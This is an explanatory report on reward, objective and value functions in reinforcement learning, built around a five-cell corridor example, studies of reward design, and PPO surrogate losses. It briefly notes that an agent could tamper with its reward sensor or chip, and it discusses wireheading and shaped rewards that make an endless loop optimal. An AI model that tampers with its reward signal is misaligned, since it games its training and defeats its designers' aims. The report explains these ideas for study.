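# Reward functions, objective functions and value functions in reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

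## States, actions, policies and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions made in sequence. A program (the agent) acts on its surroundings (the environment) over many steps. After each step it receives a number (the reward), and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used this framework for arcade games, robot arms that pick up parts, and office robots that collect empty cans and must keep their batteries charged.

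Reinforcement learning uses three functions that are easy to confuse. The reward function assigns a number to a single step, and a person writes it or a program learns it from data. The objective function, which the designer chooses, ranks policies (complete rules for behaving), usually by their expected reward. The value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation, and is determined by the other two functions, the workings of the environment and a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

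Reward, value and objective functions are easy to confuse. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. The usual notation also makes it easy to confuse value with objective. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, writes the quantity that an agent should maximise as the value function at the starting state, and Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls the expected reward from the start "the value of a policy". Neither is wrong, since the two numbers are equal at the starting state. But using the same letter for both obscures the difference between a value function, which gives a prediction at every state, and an objective, which is a criterion for choosing among policies.

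### The Markov decision process

Researchers state most of the theory in terms of the Markov decision process (MDP). Its elements appear in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), which describes a physical system characterised at any time by a set of "state variables". Someone must make decisions about the system at certain moments. The name goes back to *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957), a RAND paper that grew out of a problem about when to replace equipment.

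A state, written s, describes the situation at one moment. It must contain enough information that, together with the chosen action, it determines the reward and the probability of each possible next state (Puterman and Chan, 2022, *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*). This requirement is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat it as a restriction on the state, which must include anything about the past that affects what happens next.

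In real problems, what the agent observes is often not a full state. A single frame of an arcade game, for example, can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Programs that play Atari games therefore usually receive the last four frames stacked together, and Castro found that changing how many frames they stack or skip greatly affects how well they play. When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP, which is far harder to solve exactly. The example below avoids this difficulty because its robot always knows where it is.

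An action, written a, is anything the agent can choose to do. Actions can be low-level, such as setting the voltage on a motor, or high-level, such as deciding to go to graduate school (both examples are from Sutton and Barto). A step need not last a fixed amount of clock time. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. The environment therefore includes a robot's motors and sensors, as well as the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs on a chip inside the robot. This boundary is a mathematical convention, and a real machine may still be able to interfere with that chip.

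The dynamics are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For any given s and a, they add up to 1. The University of Washington lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* work through Tetris as an example. The state is the arrangement of filled cells on the board plus the piece about to fall. With k cells and seven kinds of piece, there are roughly 2ᵏ × 7 states, somewhat fewer in practice because some arrangements cannot occur. An action is a column and an orientation for the piece, with about forty combinations. The board then changes deterministically, and only the next piece is random.

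An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a rule for choosing the starting state. The reward function is written R(s, a, s′) here because the reward may depend on the state left, the action taken and the state reached. Control engineers use other names for the same structure. They call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, write x and u instead of s and a, and usually aim to minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

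The policy is deliberately missing from that list. Puterman and Chan class policies among the "derived objects", which arise once the model is in place but are not part of it. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, so it amounts to a lookup table. More elaborate policies could use the whole history of the process or keep randomising, but for problems without a deadline there is, under several standard criteria, a best policy that does neither. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on the time remaining. A hockey team that is losing with seconds left may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which would be a terrible idea in the first minute. If the time remaining is counted as part of the state, the best action again depends only on the state.

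Once a policy and a starting state are in place, chance and the dynamics do the rest. The result is a trajectory, the record of one course of events:

s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, …

Here rₜ is the reward for the step that begins at time t, so rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). If the rewards follow from the states and actions, as they do throughout the example, the probability of a particular trajectory from a known start is a product with two factors for every step, one from the policy and one from the dynamics:

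π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent has a say only in the π factors. Everything it can achieve, it achieves by making some trajectories likelier than others.

### Return and discounting

The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Usually it is a discounted sum, in which each reward shrinks by a factor γ (gamma, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

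Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Sutton and Barto label the rewards differently (their Rₜ₊₁ is the rₜ used here) and note that both conventions are common. The numbers come out the same. Taking γ out of all terms but the first gives a relation on which a great deal of the theory rests:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

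The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after.

One reason to discount rewards is to be able to compare processes that never end. A process that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, and so does one that gives 2. With γ = 0.9, the first has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the second a return of 20. The other reason is to favor reaching rewards sooner. The *Markov Decision Problems* notes describe a robot that gets 100 points for reaching its goal and nothing for any other move. Without discounting, it has no reason to hurry, because it gets the same 100 points however long it takes. The notes also give another interpretation, in which γ is the probability of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 then has a one-in-ten chance of dying after every move and can expect to make about ten moves in all.

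If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, while γ = 1 gives all rewards equal weight. Setting γ = 1 is safe when every episode is sure to end, but otherwise the sum of rewards may not converge.

Murphy says that choosing a proper discount factor γ is up to the designer, just as choosing the reward function is, though many authors include γ in the definition of the MDP. Castro shows that running the same algorithm with two discount factors may produce two different "optimal" policies, and nothing in the environment determines which is better. A version of this problem has existed for years in Atari research, where programs train on discounted rewards but researchers report undiscounted scores, so the published scores measure something other than what most of the programs were optimising. A fixed γ has worked well for games and other tasks with clear aims, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking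 the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established that it is a suitable general model of human preferences.

For these reasons, this report treats γ as part of the objective rather than part of the MDP. The Washington notes similarly distinguish a Markov decision *process*, which describes the world and its rewards, from a Markov decision *problem*, which adds the discount factor, any time limit, and the criterion for an optimal policy.

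### A robot in a corridor

All the later sections use the same example, a very small MDP that still contains a real choice. A robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it chooses to move one cell left or right, and it always moves in the chosen direction. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode, which is one complete run from start to finish. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10, entering cell 1 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Murphy uses a similar example, with five cells in a line and an exit at each end, but only one exit gives a reward. Here, the robot must choose between a small reward next to its starting cell and a larger one farther away.

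The states are the five cells, and the actions are left and right. The robot moves without error, so each action leads to one next cell with probability 1, and a short table lists both the dynamics and the reward function.

| Cell | Action | Next cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | 1 (end) | 1 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 5 (end) | 10 |

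The end cells have no rows. By convention, a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives no further reward, so the robot receives the 10 only once, when it enters.

Two routes lead straight to an exit. Going right, the robot passes through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 and receives the rewards 0, 0 and 10:

G₀ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

Going left, it steps from cell 2 into cell 1 and receives a single reward, which counts in full:

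G₀ = 1

The right-hand route takes three steps, but the reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9 only twice, because the first reward on any route is not discounted. Discounting once per step would give 7.29 and 0.9, which are in the same order but don't match the definition. The relation between successive returns gives the same answer when applied backwards from the last step. The return is 10 for the last step, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the last two, and 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for all three.

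The robot could also take an indirect route, going from cell 2 to 3, back to 2, and then right to cell 5. That takes five steps and returns 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. Each such detour on the way to cell 5 multiplies the return by another 0.81, and a robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 forever has a return of 0. With γ = 1, detours on the way to cell 5 would not reduce the return. The direct route to cell 5 returns 10γ², so if γ were below about 0.32, the robot would do better to take the nearby reward of 1.

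A policy for the corridor specifies an action for each of the three cells where the robot can still move, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. Under four of them, the robot goes left from cell 2 and finishes immediately with a return of 1. Their actions for cells 3 and 4 make no difference because the robot never reaches those cells. Under the other four, the robot goes right from cell 2. Three of these turn it back at cell 3 or cell 4, so it moves back and forth forever, and the fourth, which goes right in every cell, takes it to cell 5.

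A policy can also choose actions at random. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin in every cell to choose between left and right. It goes straight into cell 1 with probability 1/2, goes straight to cell 5 with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and turns back at least once before reaching an exit with probability 3/8. The return can therefore differ from run to run, so comparing this policy with "right everywhere" requires a rule for reducing the distribution of returns to one number.

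## Reward functions: what they score and who writes them

Someone had to choose the corridor's rewards of 10, 1 and 0. They also had to decide what a reward may depend on, and whether the rewards should only define the task or also help the robot learn it.

### Three forms of the reward function

Researchers write reward functions in three forms. R(s) depends only on the state, R(s, a) depends on the state and the action taken there, and R(s, a, s′) also depends on the state the action leads to.

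If R(s) scores the state that the robot reaches, rewards of 10 for cell 5 and 1 for cell 1 reproduce the corridor exactly. Under another common convention, R(s) scores the state that the robot currently occupies. The robot then collects its reward one step later, which shrinks every return by the same factor but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Neither convention lets the reward depend on the action. If the robot could walk or sprint from cell 3 to cell 4, and sprinting wore out its motors, R(s) would score both the same. But a reward that depends only on states is less tied to one set of dynamics. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) recommends this form when the reward has to carry over to new dynamics or new tasks. For example, if someone swaps the robot's left and right controls, a reward of 10 for reaching cell 5 still describes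 the same task, while a reward of 10 for pressing "right" in cell 4 does not.

R(s, a) can charge for sprinting, but it can't tell apart two outcomes of the same action. In the corridor this makes no difference, because each action has only one outcome. Suppose, though, that the floor of cell 4 is slippery, so that a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. R(s, a, s′) still gives 10 for arriving and 0 for slipping. R(s, a) has to use one number for both, and the usual choice is the average:

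R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

(The sum runs over all possible next states s′.) Averaging leaves the expected return unchanged, at about 9.76 for a robot that keeps trying to go right from cell 4. But individual returns change a lot. With the original rewards, a robot that slips once and then succeeds has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the averaged rewards, its return is 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2, more than the 8 it would get for succeeding the first time.

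Averaging the rewards is harmless as long as the designer cares only about the expected return. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) shows that it can matter when the designer cares about risk. The paper's example is a shop that can stock two items and trades for two periods with random demand. The best expected profit is 6.5625 with either reward function, and the same ordering policy achieves it. But the best possible chance of making at least 9 is 0.3125 when calculated with the true rewards and 0.1875 with the averaged ones, and the two calculations lead to different policies.

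These limits apply to a given set of states, and a designer can use a simpler reward function by adding more states. A textbook problem, aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, has the reader convert an MDP with R(s, a, s′) into one with R(s, a), and that into one with R(s), so that the optimal policies correspond exactly. *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) solves it by adding a halfway state to each transition. The halfway state records the previous state, the action and the next state, and it carries the reward. Since every move now takes two steps, the discount factor becomes √γ, and each reward must be multiplied by 1/√γ to compensate. In the corridor, the 10 becomes about 10.54, and the direct route still returns 8.1.

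None of the three forms can refer to the more distant past. For example, a reward given only the first time the robot enters cell 3 requires a state that records whether the robot has been there before. Sometimes nobody knows what the state should record. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that must follow instructions such as shearing a sheep for wool. A single transition may not show whether the agent has succeeded, so one such system used a learned reward model that takes the last several video frames and the instruction as input.

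### Reward function, reward signal and utility function

A reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, and the reward signal is the number the agent receives. If a faulty sensor in the corridor registers cell 4 as cell 5, the rule still assigns 0 to entering cell 4, but the robot receives 10. The robot's learning algorithm uses only the signal, so it will learn to go to cell 4. An agent could also cause such a mismatch by tampering with the sensor.

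The reward signal can differ from the reward function even when nothing is broken, because the signal may be random. A slot machine, for example, pays out different amounts for the same pull of the lever. For such cases, *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines an expected reward function, which gives the average signal for each state and action.

An animal's reward signals arise inside its body, for instance in its dopamine system. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore call the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward comes from the environment, seriously misleading for animals. They split the environment into an external part and an internal part, and place the source of reward in the internal part.

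In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome so that preferred gambles have a higher expected number. In the corridor, an outcome is an entire trajectory. The discounted return is one possible utility function. It assigns 8.1 to the direct route to cell 5, while the rewards along that route are 0, 0 and 10. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe a designer's goals this way, as a reward function plus a rule for accumulating rewards over a trajectory.

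But a designer may have preferences that can't be split into rewards for single steps. For example, they could prefer trajectories in which the robot passes through cell 3 an even number of times. This is a valid utility function, but no rewards for steps between the five cells add up to it, with or without discounting, because successive loops between cells 2 and 3 would have to alternately raise and lower the total.

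### The two jobs of a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. Alice must first decide what the task is, then express it in a form Bob can learn from, such as a reward function. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob perceives only part of it and has to find out the rest by acting.

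Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg's doctoral thesis with separating two roles of the reward function. The reward function defines the task, and it provides "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it efficiently. Their own theorems concern only the first role.

A reward function that does the first job well may do the second badly. In a corridor of a thousand cells with a single reward at the far end, the reward defines the task perfectly, but a robot that starts out moving at random will almost never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. The obvious remedy is to add rewards along the way, and these can change the task. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 3 for each entry into cell 4 of the original corridor, to draw the robot towards cell 5. Going straight to the exit now returns 2.7 + 8.1 = 10.8. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever returns 2.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.2,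 so the best policy never leaves. (Potential shaping, a way of adding rewards that cancel out around any such loop, avoids this.)

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto tell designers to use reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". But they also describe an agent that gets a bonus for actions it has not tried in a while, purely to make it explore.

Sorg and colleagues argue that designers should often give an agent a reward function that differs from their own. Designers usually use the same function for both, which Sorg and colleagues call a confound. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A worm can be eight steps away, so a bird that plans only four steps ahead often sees no reward and moves at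 random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, and searched for the best weighting of the two rewards. At intermediate planning depths, the bird then ate far more worms than it did with the designer's reward alone, in some cases as many as a bird that planned two steps further without the added reward. At a depth of eight or more, the added reward gave no advantage.

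In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward alone, it ate about one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate 600. With the best combined reward, which gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, it ate 7,450. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 11,530, so the novelty reward made up for much, but not all, of the bird's poor memory.

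These results suggest that a separate reward for the learner compensates for the learner's limits. An agent with unlimited foresight and a correct model of its world would not need one, since it would do best by maximising the designer's reward directly.

### Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for the best reward

Singh and colleagues had already studied the same separation with evolution in the designer's place. Evolution "cares" only about reproductive success, but animals seek food, warmth and novelty. To model this, they use a fitness function F, which assigns a number to an agent's whole life history h, and a reward function r, which the agent learns from during its life. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over a range of environments:

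r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the life of an agent that learns from r

Their first experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid that walls divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. Fitness goes up by 1 for each step the agent is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state by trial and error.

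Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Each function assigns a reward between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The most literal translation of fitness, with a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent, even though thirst itself does not reduce fitness. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent drank when it should have been eating.

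A perfect planner would not need the penalty, because it could work out that it has to drink in order to eat. The Q-learner has to discover this and gets no food until it does, so the penalty builds the connection into the reward from the start.

The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than it usually did (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, which an observer might well describe as playing. When food appeared, they were ready to eat at nearly full speed, while agents with the best fitness-based reward started to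 learn about boxes only then.

In both experiments, the reward function encodes facts that are true in every environment, such as that water is needed or that boxes contain food. Each agent learns its own value function, which encodes facts specific to its environment, such as which corner the water is in.

These worlds are very small, and an exhaustive search found the best reward functions. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses no central search. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on each agent's own age and energy, so rewards that help the population grow should spread.

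### Trial-and-error reward design

Human designers usually search much less systematically. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues suspected that trial and error produces reward functions that work only with the algorithm and settings the designer used. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

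To test this, they returned to the hungry and thirsty agent, now with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so a reward function that did well under one setting did not reliably do well under another. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates) gave 0.11.

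The learning-rate result is clearer evidence because changing the learning rate affects only how the agent learns, while changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the rankings of the reward functions had little or no correlation, and for the sixth the correlation was only 0.25. With the same reward function, an agent spent a total of about 232,000 steps without hunger during training under one algorithm and 107 under another.

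The 107 functions came from a study of 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task while thinking aloud. The available algorithms could all learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added something to it. Sixteen of the 30 finally chose a reward function whose best policy was wrong when food and water were in opposite corners. Twenty-two participants had tried several functions and chosen one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test of overfitting, since the participants had not been designing for all three algorithms.

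The recordings show where many of the wrong reward functions came from. In 83% of the sessions, the participant rated how good each situation was by itself. Typically, they gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best situation, −1 to being both, as the worst, and values in between to the other two. But the algorithm adds the rewards up. The table compares the results of this reasoning with the designer's measure of success and the best reward that Singh and colleagues found.

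| Situation | Measure of success | Best reward in Singh and colleagues | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this participant's reward function is to drink forever and never eat, even though the numbers look reasonable as ratings. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while one that goes to eat will get thirsty and lose up to 1 per step on the way back. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent stay at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

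A rating of how good it is to be in a situation is closer to a value than to a reward, because it tends to include what the situation will lead to. In the study's task, being free of thirst is good mainly because it makes eating possible, so a designer who rewards it directly treats a means as an end. The study covers only this toy task, which has a known measure of success, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that trained people can make this mistake in an hour's work on a reward function with only four numbers. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the true problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This gives researchers a fixed measure for comparing algorithms.

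### What corresponds to reward in a human being?

If reinforcement learning is a model of how people learn and choose, something in people should serve as the reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium in Amherst, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives two requirements for any candidate. It has to supply learning signals, so it should be simple enough to be innate. It also has to be what the person fundamentally values and tries to achieve. A single number meets both requirements in a standard MDP, but it is hard to find anything in people that meets both.

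According to nativism, reward consists of innate signals triggered by stimuli such as rich food, sex and injury. Money and other learned attractions matter because they predict those signals. This view fits the learning algorithms well, and much of neuroscience implicitly assumes it. De Font-Reaulx objects that it makes science and love mere means of triggering innate signals. It also implies that the ideal life would be pressing a button that produces the signal directly (wireheading), but people tend to regard such behaviour as a disorder and can resist it on reflection.

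The nativist can partly answer the first objection with the work of Singh and colleagues, who treat curiosity and play as innate rewards in their own right. On this view, a scientist's curiosity need not be a roundabout way of getting food. However, adding more innate rewards does not solve the problem of the button.

The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving a terminal goal, something a person wants for its own sake. Such a goal may be as sophisticated as proving a mathematical conjecture or seeing one's children flourish. This meets the demand about values but doesn't explain where the goals come from. If people learn their terminal goals, that learning must already have had an aim, which a terminal goal was supposed to supply. Proving a conjecture also seems very different from tasting sugar, which plainly does train behaviour.

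In de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the mind aims at a quantity he calls basic value, which it cannot observe directly, and innate reward signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares this with vision, where the image on the retina gives the brain information about how far away an object is but is not itself the distance. In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each transition, u_θ(s, a, s′), and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ. The standard MDP is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same number.

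On this account, the button is no longer tempting, because a signal that an agent has produced itself is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a person has learned to discount. The account also explains how a person can want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it contains, without eating it first. Ordinary learning algorithms still find the right values, under suitable conditions, provided that the signal equals basic value on average for each transition. They fail to find them if, for example, healthy eating is valuable but the signal tracks sugar.

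The difficulty is that it is unclear what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who strives for holiness and whose psychology would make sense even if nothing in the world were holy. De Font-Reaulx says it is a further question whether anything makes such estimates of value accurate, but the answer to the button problem seems to depend on it. A manufactured signal can mislead only if there is something for it to be wrong about, and in Kurt's case it is unclear what that would be.

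## Objective functions: how rewards are turned into a ranking of policies

The corridor's rewards score single steps, but the designer has to choose a whole policy. An objective function, J(π), assigns one number to each policy π and so puts all policies in order. The usual choice is the expected return from the starting state:

J(π) = E[G₀]

J(π) is the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by how probable each one is under π. With γ = 0.9, going right in every cell has J = 8.1 and going left from cell 2 has J = 1. Choosing left or right by coin toss in every cell has J ≈ 2.37, so it ranks between the other two.

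### One reward function, opposite rankings

Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.1 turns this order upside down, although every reward stays the same.

| Policy | J with γ = 0.9 | J with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every cell | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss in every cell | 2.37 | 0.51 |
| Left from cell 2 | 1 | 1 |

Going right and going left have the same discounted return when 10γ² = 1, which is at γ ≈ 0.316. The best policy therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function.

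Changing γ is only one way to get a different objective from the same rewards. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the total, discounted, average-reward and constrained forms. The table adds a risk-sensitive form and an entropy-regularised one. (Whether every goal fits some such form is a separate question.)

| Objective | J(π) | Effect on the ranking |
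|---|---|---|
| Total return | E[Σ rₜ] | Delay costs nothing |
| Discounted return | E[Σ γᵗrₜ] | Earlier rewards count for more |
| Average reward | limit of (1/H) × E[r₀ + … + r_H₋₁] as H grows | One-off rewards count for nothing |
| Conditional value at risk | mean return over the worst fraction α of runs | Only bad runs count |
| Constrained | E[G₀], subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ | Policies that break a limit drop out |
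| Entropy-regularised | E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + τHₜ)] | Policies that vary their actions move up |

Designers often care about the total return but train agents on the discounted one. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) give an example where the two returns rank policies in opposite orders. An agent in state 1 receives a reward of −1 for moving to state 2. From there it can leave for good, with a reward of −1, or go back to state 1, with a reward of γ. Leaving straight away has a total return of −2, while looping forever loses 1 − γ on every lap, so its total return falls without limit. But the discounted return is −1 for looping forever and −1 − γ for leaving, so the endless loop ranks first.

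Yin and colleagues say that this happens however close γ is to 1, but that is true only because the reward function in their example depends on γ. If the reward for going back stays fixed at 0.9, leaving ranks first for any discount factor above about 0.97. One of their remedies is to give the terminal state its own value. In the original example, any value above 1/γ is enough.

Average reward suits tasks that never end. In the corridor, it is useful only if someone puts the robot back in cell 2 after every run, since otherwise every policy averages 0. With these resets, going right earns 10 every three steps, or 3.33 per step, and going left earns 1 per step. If the nearer reward were 4, going left would have the higher average, though going right would still have the higher return in a single run.

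Conditional value at risk can rank policies differently from expected return only when returns vary between runs. Suppose a trapdoor in cell 4 ends 30% of the runs that reach it, with no reward. Going right still has the higher expected return, 0.7 × 8.1 = 5.67. But the robot gets nothing in the worst quarter of those runs, so going left ranks first at α = 0.25. Going right ranks first when α is above about 0.34.

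A constraint can make a randomised policy strictly the best. Suppose the robot may take at most two steps on average. Going left takes one step and going right takes three, so its best policy is to choose between them with equal probability in cell 2, for an expected return of 4.55. Designers can also replace such a limit with a penalty. If each step is penalised by 3.55, going left and going right have the same return after the penalty. *Think in Blocks* (2025) tries this for a language model, with penalties on the number and length of its blocks of reasoning, but reports that the resulting loss had too many settings and was unstable.

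In the entropy-regularised form, Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities at step t. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The weight τ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the best corridor policy turns back from cell 4 about 17% of the time. This reduces the reward the robot collects, but it keeps the robot trying alternatives, which is useful while it is still learning.

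### Intended goal, training objective and surrogate loss

People use "objective" for three different things. The intended goal is what the designer wants, such as a language model that answers questions truthfully. The training objective is the function J that the designer writes down to stand in for that goal. The surrogate loss is the function that the optimiser (the program that adjusts the policy's parameters) differentiates at each update.

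In ordinary language-model training, the last two are close. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, starts by aiming to make a given sentence as probable as possible. The sentence's probability is a product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word). If a model guessed at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probability of a nine-token sentence would be around 10⁻⁴¹. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a manageable sum, and reversing the sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise. For any one sentence, neither step changes which model is best.

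Reinforcement learning is harder because the policy generates its own data. Changing the parameters changes which trajectories occur, and nobody can add up all of them. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution, which rewrites the gradient of J as an average over trajectories that the current policy has produced:

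∇J = E[Σ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The dynamics drop out because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. In practice, a program collects some runs and differentiates the sum of Gₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), treating the runs and their returns as constants.

The corridor shows how this surrogate differs from J. Let p be the probability of going right in cell 2, and let the robot always go right after that. Then J = 8.1p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7.1p, which is highest at p = 1. If p is now 0.5, half the collected runs go each way, and the surrogate to maximise is

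0.5 × 8.1 × log p + 0.5 × 1 × log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the surrogate's slope is 7.1, the same as the slope of J. But its maximum is at p = 8.1/9.1, or about 0.89, so an optimiser that kept maximising it on the same runs would leave the robot going left about one time in nine. The surrogate is reliable only near the policy that produced the data, so the robot has to make a small change to its policy and then collect new runs.

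Collecting runs is expensive, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long a standard algorithm for language models, uses each batch several times. It works with the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and with the advantage A, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve from that state. For each action, the surrogate to maximise is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

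where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains for a closely related algorithm, the samples, old probabilities and advantages all stay fixed during differentiation. In the corridor at p = 0.5, going right has an advantage of 3.55 and going left one of −3.55. With ε = 0.2, the surrogate is flat once p reaches 0.6, although J keeps rising all the way to 1. The flat part removes the incentive to go further on this batch but doesn't forbid it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point: clipping changes the objective and does not keep the ratios inside the interval.

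PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. This loss measures the critic's accuracy, not how well the policy does. If the robot always goes left, a critic can predict the robot's return perfectly and have a loss of 0, even though J is only 1.

### When the surrogate changes the objective

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. Shen and colleagues set γ = 1 because every response ends. The reward often comes only at the end, as a single score for the whole response.

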